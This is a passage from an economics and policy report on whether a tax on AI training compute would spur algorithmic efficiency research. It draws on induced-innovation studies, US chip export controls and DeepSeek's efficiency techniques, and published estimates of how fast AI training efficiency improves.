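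In another simulation, the supply of rare earths falls by 20 per cent worldwide and there is no export tax. This is closer to a compute tax that applies in every country. Research everywhere shifts towards saving rare earths, but outside China the industries that rely on them no longer expand relative to others. Welfare falls in China and abroad. China also earns less from its rare earths, because users save so much that the higher price does not make up for the smaller quantity.

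Rare earths are also a tiny expense. Even in storage batteries, the most dependent industry in the data, a dollar of final demand requires only about 0.7 cents' worth of rare earths. A firm can absorb a tripling of such a cost while it looks for alternatives. Compute is a major expense for a frontier laboratory, and a steep tax on it would leave less money for everything else.

### Can regulation pay for itself?

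The rare-earth results resemble a claim that the business economist Michael Porter made in the 1990s about environmental regulation. The weak form of the Porter hypothesis is that regulation stimulates innovation, and the strong form is that this innovation more than repays the cost of complying, leaving regulated firms better off.

The weak form has reasonable support, though the effects can be small. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre (2016) studied the European Union's carbon market, which covers only installations that meet certain criteria, so similar firms can be inside or outside it. Firms inside the market increased their low-carbon patenting. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, describes an earlier study of American industries by Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer. When an industry's spending on pollution control was 10 per cent higher, its research on it was only about 1.5 per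 cent higher, and Jaffe and Palmer found no link between the spending and patents.

The type of regulation may matter too. *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019), a review by the American think tank ITIF, reports one study in which market-based policies consistently led to more innovation and other policies did not. A tax is a market-based policy, so this finding favours the view that a compute tax would prompt more efficiency research than, for example, a rule prescribing particular training methods.

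There is much less evidence for the strong form. It holds only if firms overlooked profitable inventions until they were regulated, or if they benefit from one another's discoveries, as in Acemoglu's examples with spillovers. The rare-earth export figures do not clearly support it, because they are relative and the model still shows losses outside China. In the appliance data, greater efficiency made products more expensive to build, which is hard to reconcile with a free gain.

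A compute tax could still increase capability even if Porter's strong hypothesis is false, because that hypothesis is about a firm's profits, while the danger from AI depends on what its models can do. In the earlier example of a $60 million research project, the tax increased capability even though it left the laboratory worse off.

### What carries over to compute

Most of these studies count patents, and 10 per cent more patents does not mean 10 per cent more efficiency. Popp warns that patents vary enormously in quality and that most have little commercial value. Some firms prefer secrecy because a patent requires them to disclose the invention, and a patented invention is not necessarily used. Classification is also noisy. One of the patents that GPT-4 selected as improving the use of rare earths was for a rubber blend used in golf balls. The problem is worse for AI, because a laboratory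 can use a better training method without patenting it or telling anyone.

In a draft covering 13 energy-intensive industries, Popp (1998) estimated that the median new patent eventually saved nearly $9 million in energy. In his simulation of a 10 per cent energy tax, firms at first saved energy mainly by substituting other inputs, but induced innovation saved much more in the long run because each invention added to the stock of knowledge. The published version has different figures, so the draft is better evidence of the mechanism than of the size of the effect.

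The speed of the response also depends on whether it is measured in patents or products. Patent applications rose within a year of a price increase, partly because inventors have good reason to file early. Products took longer, and Newell and colleagues allowed three years for energy prices to affect the technology of the appliances on sale, since manufacturers had to redesign them and retool. Ley and colleagues found that the effect on patents grew with the lag. Laboratories could probably use a new algorithm sooner because it needs no new tools, but they would still need time to discover it.

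Of these studies, only the one on appliances gives elasticities that can be compared directly with the value of one. Suppose a tax raises the price of a FLOP by 50 per cent. If algorithms responded as strongly as room air conditioners did, A would rise by 42 per cent and a unit of effective compute would cost only 5 per cent more. If they responded as weakly as gas water heaters, A would rise by 6 per cent and a unit would cost 42 per cent more. The tax would barely restrain a laboratory in the first case, but in the second it would work almost as if algorithms could not improve.

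The difference comes largely from the cost of efficiency, which was ten times as steep for water heaters as for room air conditioners. Evidence from household appliances doesn't show whether training algorithms fall within that range, let alone where.

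## Whether scarce chips made Chinese AI laboratories more efficient

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese laboratories have had to rely on weaker chips, chips they bought earlier, or chips obtained through cloud rental and smuggling, while American laboratories could buy whatever they could afford. This is the nearest thing to a test of how AI developers respond to scarce compute. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and many commentators took this as the test's result.

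### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has repeatedly revised the controls. The first rules kept Nvidia's H100, then a leading chip for training, out of China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which complied with the rules but matched the H100's performance, according to *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND. BIS banned the H800 in October 2023, but Chinese companies could still buy the H20, whose computing performance RAND describes as 6.7 times worse than the H100's.

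The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of open AI models, reports that in January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for the more powerful H200 class case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

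Later changes tightened the rules for Chinese companies abroad. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that on 31 May BIS confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is based. On 16 November BIS addressed rented computing. Barik's *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* explains that Chinese companies had been using restricted chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s.

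### How a limit on chips compares with a tax

A limit on quantity has an implicit price, which is what the buyer would pay for one more unit. Suppose a laboratory pays $1 per 10^18 FLOP but can't buy as many as it wants, and would pay $1.50 for another 10^18. An algorithm that saves FLOP is then as valuable to the laboratory as if a tax had raised the price to $1.50.

In the one-laboratory model with a demand elasticity of 0.5, a limit that cuts training compute by 22 per cent creates this implicit price, and the laboratory raises A by 8 per cent, just as it would under a 50 per cent tax. A limit that halves training compute more than triples the implicit price. The laboratory then raises A by 26 per cent, but its effective compute still falls by 37 per cent.

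But a tax, unlike a limit, takes money from the laboratory. The laboratory with a fixed budget of $150 million spends $50 million on efficiency research whether or not there is a tax. If a limit held it to the same two-thirds of its original FLOP, it would spend only $67 million on compute and could put the other $83 million into research, which would raise A by 29 per cent. Export controls could therefore prompt more efficiency research than a tax that cut compute by the same amount, unless smugglers charged enough extra for chips to use up the savings.

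The controls also apply only to some laboratories. American researchers can still experiment with as many chips as they can afford, and Chinese researchers can copy whatever the Americans publish. A Chinese company can also respond by switching to better domestic chips, much as British mills switched to Indian cotton. Switching chips would not reduce a compute tax charged per FLOP.

### What DeepSeek did to save compute and memory

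DeepSeek-V3 is a transformer, the usual design for language models, with 671 billion weights. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek saved operations, memory and time.

Most of the saving in operations comes from a mixture of experts. An ordinary network uses every weight to process every token. DeepSeek divided most layers into 256 small sub-networks, called experts, plus one that is always active. For each token, a router scores the 256 experts and selects the eight with the highest scores, so only 37 billion weights are used. Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mainly adjusted the routing scores instead, lowering them slightly for overloaded experts and raising them for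 underused ones after each training step.

Latent attention saves memory, which helps mostly when people use the finished model. As a transformer works through a text, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token, and uses them when processing later tokens. V3 instead stores one much shorter list compressed from the two. This shrinks the stored data by up to 93.3 per cent, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on running DeepSeek's models on Chinese hardware.

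DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover only a narrow range, so one unusually large number can spoil the precision of the others that share its scale. To limit this, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale. It also moved running totals into a more precise format at regular intervals, because the H800 otherwise keeps them to only about 14 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

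The last problem was communication, because V3's experts sit on different machines and moving data between them took about as long as the computation itself. The H800 made this harder because Nvidia had slowed its links to other chips to comply with the export rules. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, splits the work into small pieces so that a chip can compute one batch while it exchanges data for another. The engineers also sent each token to at most four machines and reserved 20 of each chip's processors for communication. With these changes, communication added almost no time.

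| Technique | What it mainly saves | Effect on a charge per training FLOP | Related work DeepSeek cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Operations per token | Large reduction | From 2017 |
| Latent attention | Memory when running the model | Little | DeepSeek-V2, 2024 |
| 8-bit training | Time and memory | None, unless the law counts an 8-bit operation as less than one FLOP | From 2017 |
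| Communication scheduling | Idle chip time | None | From 2018 |

Of DeepSeek's efficiency techniques, only mixture of experts would save it much under a compute tax. The export controls made chip time, memory and fast connections scarce, and the company economised on all three. A tax per FLOP would make only the operations more expensive, so it would encourage a narrower range of research.

### What V3 cost

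A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token. V3 has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A model that used all 671 billion weights for every token would need about 18 times as many operations on the same data. It would probably also be better, so the gain in A from the mixture of experts is much smaller than 18-fold.

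Training V3 took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. DeepSeek's well-known cost figure of $5.576 million assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, about an eighth as many as Meta used for Llama 3 405B, a large American model, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

The $5.576 million covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, which are the costs of discovering a better algorithm. The company reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, puts their cost at about $1 billion but cautions that nobody outside the company can be sure the report is true. If it is, the final run used about 4 per cent of the company's chips for two months. A shortage of chips would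 then have limited DeepSeek's experiments, or its ability to train a larger model, more than it limited this run.

### Moonshot's claim for Kimi K3

In July 2026, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, introduced its K3 model. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that the model has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of its predecessor, K2. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* interprets this as how much the model improves for a given amount of training compute, which is close to A.

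*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a summary of Moonshot's longer account, lists several changes that contributed to the efficiency gain. Three-quarters of K3's attention layers keep a fixed-size summary of the preceding text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text doubles the work in those layers instead of quadrupling it. Each layer can also draw on the results of much earlier layers, and the model uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Part of the gain comes from better data and training methods. Moonshot also adopted several of DeepSeek's published ideas, including latent attention.

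Moonshot measured the 2.5-fold gain itself, and the gain isn't unusually large. *Kimi K2* appeared in July 2025, a year before K3. RAND's figure for the whole industry is that the compute needed halves about every eight months, which is equivalent to a gain of about 2.8-fold a year.

Moonshot applied the gain to a large model. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 104 billion as the number active for each token, more than three times as many as in K2. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, didn't price K3 as a cheap substitute for American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released a few weeks before K3, activates only 49 billion weights per token, so the two laboratories chose to use quite different amounts of compute per token under the same export controls.

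### The dispute over the cause

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls caused DeepSeek's innovation. On this view, laboratories with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not succeed by filling more buildings with the best chips. This is Hicks's hypothesis applied to compute, but Brookings offers no data to test it.

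V3's design gives the argument some support, because a laboratory with unlimited H100s would have had less reason to reserve part of every chip for managing slow connections. This suggests that scarcity influenced how DeepSeek used its chips, but the communication work did not reduce the number of FLOP that training required.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor firms in which those affected by the export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But such firms have a reason to develop replacements for chips that China can no longer buy, or chips that they can still sell there, so their patents are weak evidence about whether AI laboratories found better algorithms.

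Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, argues that V3 fit an existing trend. In January 2025 he guessed that better hardware and algorithms together were cutting the cost of training a model of given quality about fourfold a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months before V3, so a model as good as Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper to train. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind on the scaling curve, so a cost eight times lower than Sonnet's would have been normal. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that meant $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper.

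Amodei has a commercial interest in the matter and favours strict export controls, and the fourfold trend is his guess. Even if he is right about the trend, scarcity may have had an effect, because a laboratory with fewer chips for experiments than its rivals might need unusual effort just to keep up. His claim that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies therefore matters more, and it depends on the unconfirmed report of 50,000 chips.

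RAND also objects that a shortage of compute limits experiments, and therefore the discovery of better methods. It argues that if having less compute produced better innovation, small start-ups would lead the field. But start-ups are a poor test of the scarcity hypothesis, because they lack money and staff as well as chips. They also spend little on compute, so in the one-laboratory model they gain little from efficiency research. The scarcity hypothesis concerns companies like DeepSeek, which had plenty of money and talent but could not freely buy chips.

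According to RAND, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has acknowledged that the embargo on high-end chips is the company's main constraint. This suggests that the embargo reduced what DeepSeek could build. It could still have increased the company's research on efficiency, as scarcity does in the one-laboratory model when demand is inelastic.

Several other explanations for DeepSeek's efficiency are hard to rule out:

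- **Stocks of good chips.** DeepSeek built a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls and trained V3 on H800s, which BIS did not ban until a year after the first rules. The shortage that V3's developers faced may have been mild. It could be worse for later models, but Barik mentions new research that questions whether DeepSeek and Moonshot have obtained Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips.
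- **Earlier research.** The V3 report cites work from 2017 on both mixtures of experts and low-precision training. DeepSeek developed these methods further but did not need a chip shortage to discover them. Latent attention is more recent, though its timing alone doesn't show that the controls caused it.
- **Distillation.** A developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, and so benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. DeepSeek says that it did this with its own R1 series. There are also reports that it used Western models, on which Amodei takes no position. If they are true, V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP understate what its capabilities cost.
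- **Talent.** Amodei credits V3 to very capable engineers. China had many of them before 2022, and they might have found the same improvements with unlimited chips.

DeepSeek may also look more exceptional than it is because it described its methods in detail, while American laboratories often keep theirs private. RAND notes that some American laboratories may already have made similar discoveries. Amodei says every leading company regularly finds improvements that reduce the compute it needs, some by a factor of two or more.

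### Comparing China and America before and after

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, come closest to comparing China and America over time. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms linked to scarce compute and counted the contributions from authors in each country. Compared with the third quarter of 2022, just before the first export controls, China's count rose relative to America's in areas including compression, faster inference, efficient fine-tuning and models for small devices. These areas mostly concern adapting and running models, whereas a compute tax would fall on training.

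The study compares the number of efficiency papers from each country, not their share of its AI research. Suppose both countries published 100 efficiency papers in the base quarter, and China later published 200 and America 120. The gap would be 80 papers. But if China's total output of AI papers had also doubled, its researchers would be no more focused on efficiency than before. Jin and colleagues report that Chinese AI research grew sharply relative to American research. Their count also begins in 2022, so it includes only three quarters before the controls, too few to show whether China was already gaining.

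They also measured how often developers copied software repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the weeks around four American policy announcements. They inferred each user's country from the time of day. Weekly copies of each language-model repository rose by 0.143 among users assigned to China and by 0.012 among those assigned to America. One announcement came on 2 December 2024, so the following weeks include the release of V3, which would have drawn attention to Chinese models anyway. And copying a repository shows interest in open models, which may not be efficient.

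To settle the dispute, a researcher would have to estimate how many FLOP Chinese and American laboratories needed to reach the same test score in several years before and after October 2022. Suppose A doubled each year in both countries before the controls and tripled each year in China afterwards. If it also tripled in America, the comparison would show no effect from the controls. If it kept doubling in America, A in China would have grown by 50 per cent a year relative to A in America.

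Such estimates would be hard to make and interpret. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, and a laboratory that is behind can improve quickly by copying. American laboratories can also adopt DeepSeek's methods, which would narrow the difference between the countries even if scarcity had led DeepSeek to discover them. Comparing Chinese laboratories that had many chips with those that had few would avoid some of these problems, if the researcher also knew how much computing power each one rented abroad.

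The rise in memory and GPU rental prices in 2025 and 2026 could provide another test. A higher market price resembles a tax more closely than an export control does, because it costs laboratories money and affects them in every country. A researcher could compare laboratories that rent at current prices with those that own their chips or signed long contracts earlier. But compute prices often rise because of strong demand for AI, which also gives laboratories more money for research, so rapid progress during a price rise would not by itself show that higher prices caused it. More expensive memory would also encourage methods such as latent attention, which save memory but barely change the number of training FLOP.

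## How fast training efficiency already improves, and what a tax could redirect

Laboratories make their training algorithms more efficient every year without a tax. In the one-laboratory model with a demand elasticity of 0.5, a 50 per cent tax raises algorithmic efficiency, A, by 8 per cent. If A triples each year, that gain equals about four weeks of ordinary progress. The importance of a gain from the tax therefore depends on the existing pace, and the amount of research a tax could redirect depends on where the existing gains come from.

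### How researchers estimate the pace

The simplest way to measure progress in training efficiency is to pick an old result and see how much less compute developers need to match it today. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019, matching it took 44 times fewer operations, so algorithmic efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

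The best-known estimate for language models is that the compute needed for a given result fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Anson Ho and co-authors produced it in 2024 by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of systems from that period. The estimate covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.5 to 64 times a year.

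A more recent estimate has to deal with the fact that models soon get nearly full marks on any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability score = k ln C + b

where C is training compute, k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b rises as algorithms and data improve. To find k, they compared small and large models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation share the same training method. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

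The result is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a gain of about twentyfold. Including statistical error, the estimated yearly gain ranges from onefold (no progress) to fiftyfold. The formula also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, but Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

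Some laboratories also have better algorithms than others at any given time, but the 2024 estimate treats them all as equal. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could badly distort the result. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest estimates measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers learn to reach an existing capability with less compute. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic improvements add to the capability of the best models.

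*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models from 2023 to 2025, including their post-training. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median efficiency gain across these lines is 16-fold a year, and the weighted average is 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, the analysis predicts a gain of about 20-fold for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

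Trend lines fitted to so few models can give absurd results. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year would give a 240-million-fold gain.

Catch-up progress is also faster because developers can distil stronger models into smaller ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of the language model BERT with 3 per cent of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation helps a follower match the leader, but it doesn't let the leader surpass its own best model with the same compute. A catch-up rate is therefore a better guide to how soon a dangerous capability will spread to developers with less compute than to how soon it will first appear.

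Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that better algorithms and data would have added about 0.3 points a year even if training compute had stayed constant, though the figure could be from 0.1 to 0.5. If the central estimate is right and efficiency gains do not depend on larger training runs, a tax high enough to stop runs from growing would still leave a little over half of the progress.

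| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in A | Time to gain 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 54 days |
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 26 days |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading language models up to 2025 | 6× | 16 days |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 12 days |
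| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 7 to 10 days |

With estimates this far apart, nobody could detect an 8 per cent effect by looking at the trend before and after a tax.

### How much comes from better data

According to Epoch AI's newsletter, these rates are hard to explain by algorithms alone. DeepSeek-V3 came almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly gain would make its training about a million times more efficient, although the two designs have a lot in common. The newsletter suggests that better data accounts for much of the difference, and cites Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) as the best version of this argument. Millidge compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics,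 code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but the tests don't cover them. Part of the measured gain in A therefore comes from training models on material that resembles the tests.

Patel and Han compared the importance of data and algorithms in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training method and a public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer training methods by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest data and method improved A by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain predicted by multiplying the two separate gains.

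These were small models, which have little room for useless information and so benefit more from careful filtering. Patel and Han think data quality might matter less for large models. They also note that much research on training methods makes large runs possible by preventing failures that don't occur in small runs.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates a similar pace from training costs. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2. Nanochat, a small open project, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The writer, who claims no expertise in training language models, guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better use of the chips for 2.5, better learning algorithms for 5 and better data for 8. Only the last two would reduce the amount owed under a tax per FLOP. Together they account for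 a 40-fold improvement over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the gains in pre-training one innovation at a time. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. A newer way of encoding each token's position improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, which transforms the signals inside the network, improved it by a factor of 1.17. The largest gain from a single component was a factor of 1.87.

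The gains also overlapped. Replacing four modern components at once made training only 1.33 times less efficient, whereas multiplying their separate effects predicted 3.55 times. Even after allowing generously for data and other innovations they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale. The 2024 estimate of a threefold yearly gain implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

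To look for the rest, they trained transformers and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the older design that transformers replaced, with 1.6 million to 29 million weights. Prediction error, above a floor that no model can beat, fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A transformer with older components had almost the same exponent as the modern one, so the newer components made about the same difference at every scale.

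Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers yields a 352-fold gain. Developers had also been dividing compute wrongly between more weights and more data, a mistake that made little difference in small runs. Correcting it multiplies the gain by 3.7. Everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose gains depend on the size of the run account for 88 per cent of the total.

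The total is very uncertain because the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times less than the scale the estimate applies to. If the difference between the two slopes were up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The experiments also exclude post-training and methods developed after 2023. The difference in slope is better supported than the total because Gundlach and colleagues measured it directly, though only in small models.

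If they are right, published rates of progress include a large gain that laboratories cannot repeat. If developers had invented nothing after the transformer and only trained larger ones each year, A would still seem to rise every year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. It would not rise when measured against the previous year's transformer.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish "compute-independent" advances, which help at any scale, from "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights, adding different methods to each. In the table, a gain of 2 means the method needed half as much compute as the plain model, and a gain below 1 means it needed more.

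| Method | Classification | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps signals at a steady scale) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with faster attention software | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares fewer tokens) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

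Sanderson and colleagues conclude that AI would continue to improve even if compute stopped growing, though the largest gains would be harder to get. Their experiment supports the first point better than the second. The compute-dependent methods improved with model size but never reached a gain above 1. When the model doubled in size, the gains from compute-independent methods shrank by about a quarter for layer normalisation and for rotary encoding, and by almost half for the two combined. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent, because sparse attention ended with a lower error than the plain model but has a gain below 1. Sanderson and colleagues' evidence of large gains at scale comes from published results, from which they estimate gains of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts.

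Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture of experts with only a twofold gain at any scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that this is too low and cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. The studies disagree about its size, with one estimating sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at only 10^20. Forethought also expects that training models to reason works better at larger scale, but admits it has no conclusive evidence.

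### What smaller runs give up

A tax that keeps training runs smaller would reduce these gains. The slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.39, where C is the transformer's training compute, so using ten times more compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

Suppose the next major design has the same kind of advantage over today's transformers. In the one-laboratory model with an elasticity of 0.5, a 50 per cent tax cuts training compute by 22 per cent. The laboratory would then get about 9 per cent less efficiency from the new design than it would without the tax, roughly cancelling the 8 per cent that the tax adds by encouraging research. If a much steeper tax kept training runs at a tenth of their untaxed size, the gain from the new design would be 59 per cent smaller. This is only an illustration, since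 the next major design's advantage may not depend on scale in this way.

A moderate tax would mostly delay such gains. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, so a laboratory that falls 22 per cent behind that trend reaches any given size about two months later. Stopping growth in compute would slow the gains much more. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that A doubled about every 7 months as runs grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. It concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would remain effective for longer than one would expect from the usual threefold yearly rate. The same reasoning applies to a tax steep enough to act like a cap.

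### What a tax could still redirect

When fuel is cheap, a carmaker can ignore fuel economy and have its engineers work on comfort or power. Drivers pay for the fuel, and may not pay much extra for a car that uses less. A higher fuel price gives the carmaker a reason to move some of those engineers to fuel economy, which fits Aghion and colleagues' finding that higher fuel prices shifted car-industry patents towards clean technologies.

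An AI laboratory has less research to redirect than a carmaker, because the invention that saves compute is usually the same one that makes models more capable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's example of an idea that doubles efficiency. A laboratory can use it to score 40 per cent on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60 per cent for $50 million instead of $100 million. Any laboratory that wants better models is already looking for such ideas, whatever a FLOP costs. The difference from cars is one of degree. A more efficient engine can also move a heavier car on the same fuel, but many things that car buyers want have little to do with fuel, whereas compute limits almost everything a model can do.

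Laboratories use more training compute than they need in one respect. Patel and Han say that leading models train on up to 100 times as much data for their size as would minimise training compute. Laboratories do this because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The standard formula for prediction error, with the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, implies that a model trained at 100 times that data ratio takes about 4.5 times as many training FLOP as the model that reaches the same error with the least training compute. The latter would have nearly five times as many weights, so every answer would cost more to produce. A tax on training but not on inference would encourage laboratories to train larger models for less time, which would raise A without any new research.

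A tax could also move people and money into training efficiency from elsewhere in the company. A laboratory might take engineers off its products, although those products bring in the revenue that pays for compute, or it might spend more on data, which a FLOP tax does not cover. Patel and Han warn that most of the datasets they tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and that improving the selection can help only to a limited extent.

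Within efficiency research, a tax might favour methods that work in small runs. Sanderson and colleagues expect such a shift if compute or data becomes scarce. Suppose a laboratory can develop only one of two methods. The first saves a third of the FLOP at any scale. The second saves nothing at the laboratory's current scale but would halve the FLOP in runs ten times larger. If its compute grows 4.1 times a year, the laboratory will reach that scale in about 20 months and may well choose the second. A tax that delayed such runs by two months would seldom change the decision, but one that delayed them by many years probably would.

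The benefit of moving researchers to efficiency depends on how much A rises with more research, which researchers call the returns to software research. If doubling all the research done so far also doubles A, the returns are 1. Epoch AI reports that estimates are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. These estimates assume that A grows threefold a year. If the real rate is closer to tenfold, the returns could be several times higher.

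These estimates give a rough value for γ, the parameter for the cost of research in the one-laboratory model, which until now has been a guess. Returns of 1 correspond to a γ of 1, the case in which the 50 per cent tax raised A by 14 per cent. Returns of 3 correspond to a γ of one-third. At the same elasticity of 0.5, the tax then raises A by 28 per cent, and effective compute still falls by 8 per cent. But the estimates assume that research produced all the past growth in A. If much of that growth came from making training runs larger, the returns to research are lower and A would respond less to the tax.

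## How a tax on experiments would slow efficiency research

A compute tax that covers experiments as well as final training runs makes efficiency research both more rewarding and more expensive. If the added expense outweighs the added reward, laboratories will do less of this research than they would without the tax, and algorithmic efficiency, A, will be lower.

### How much compute goes to experiments

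Final training runs account for a small part of what laboratories spend on developing models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on training the models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The $5 billion estimate is based on OpenAI's investor documents, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, which Epoch AI assumed meant two, so it doubled that figure.

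In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) added two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
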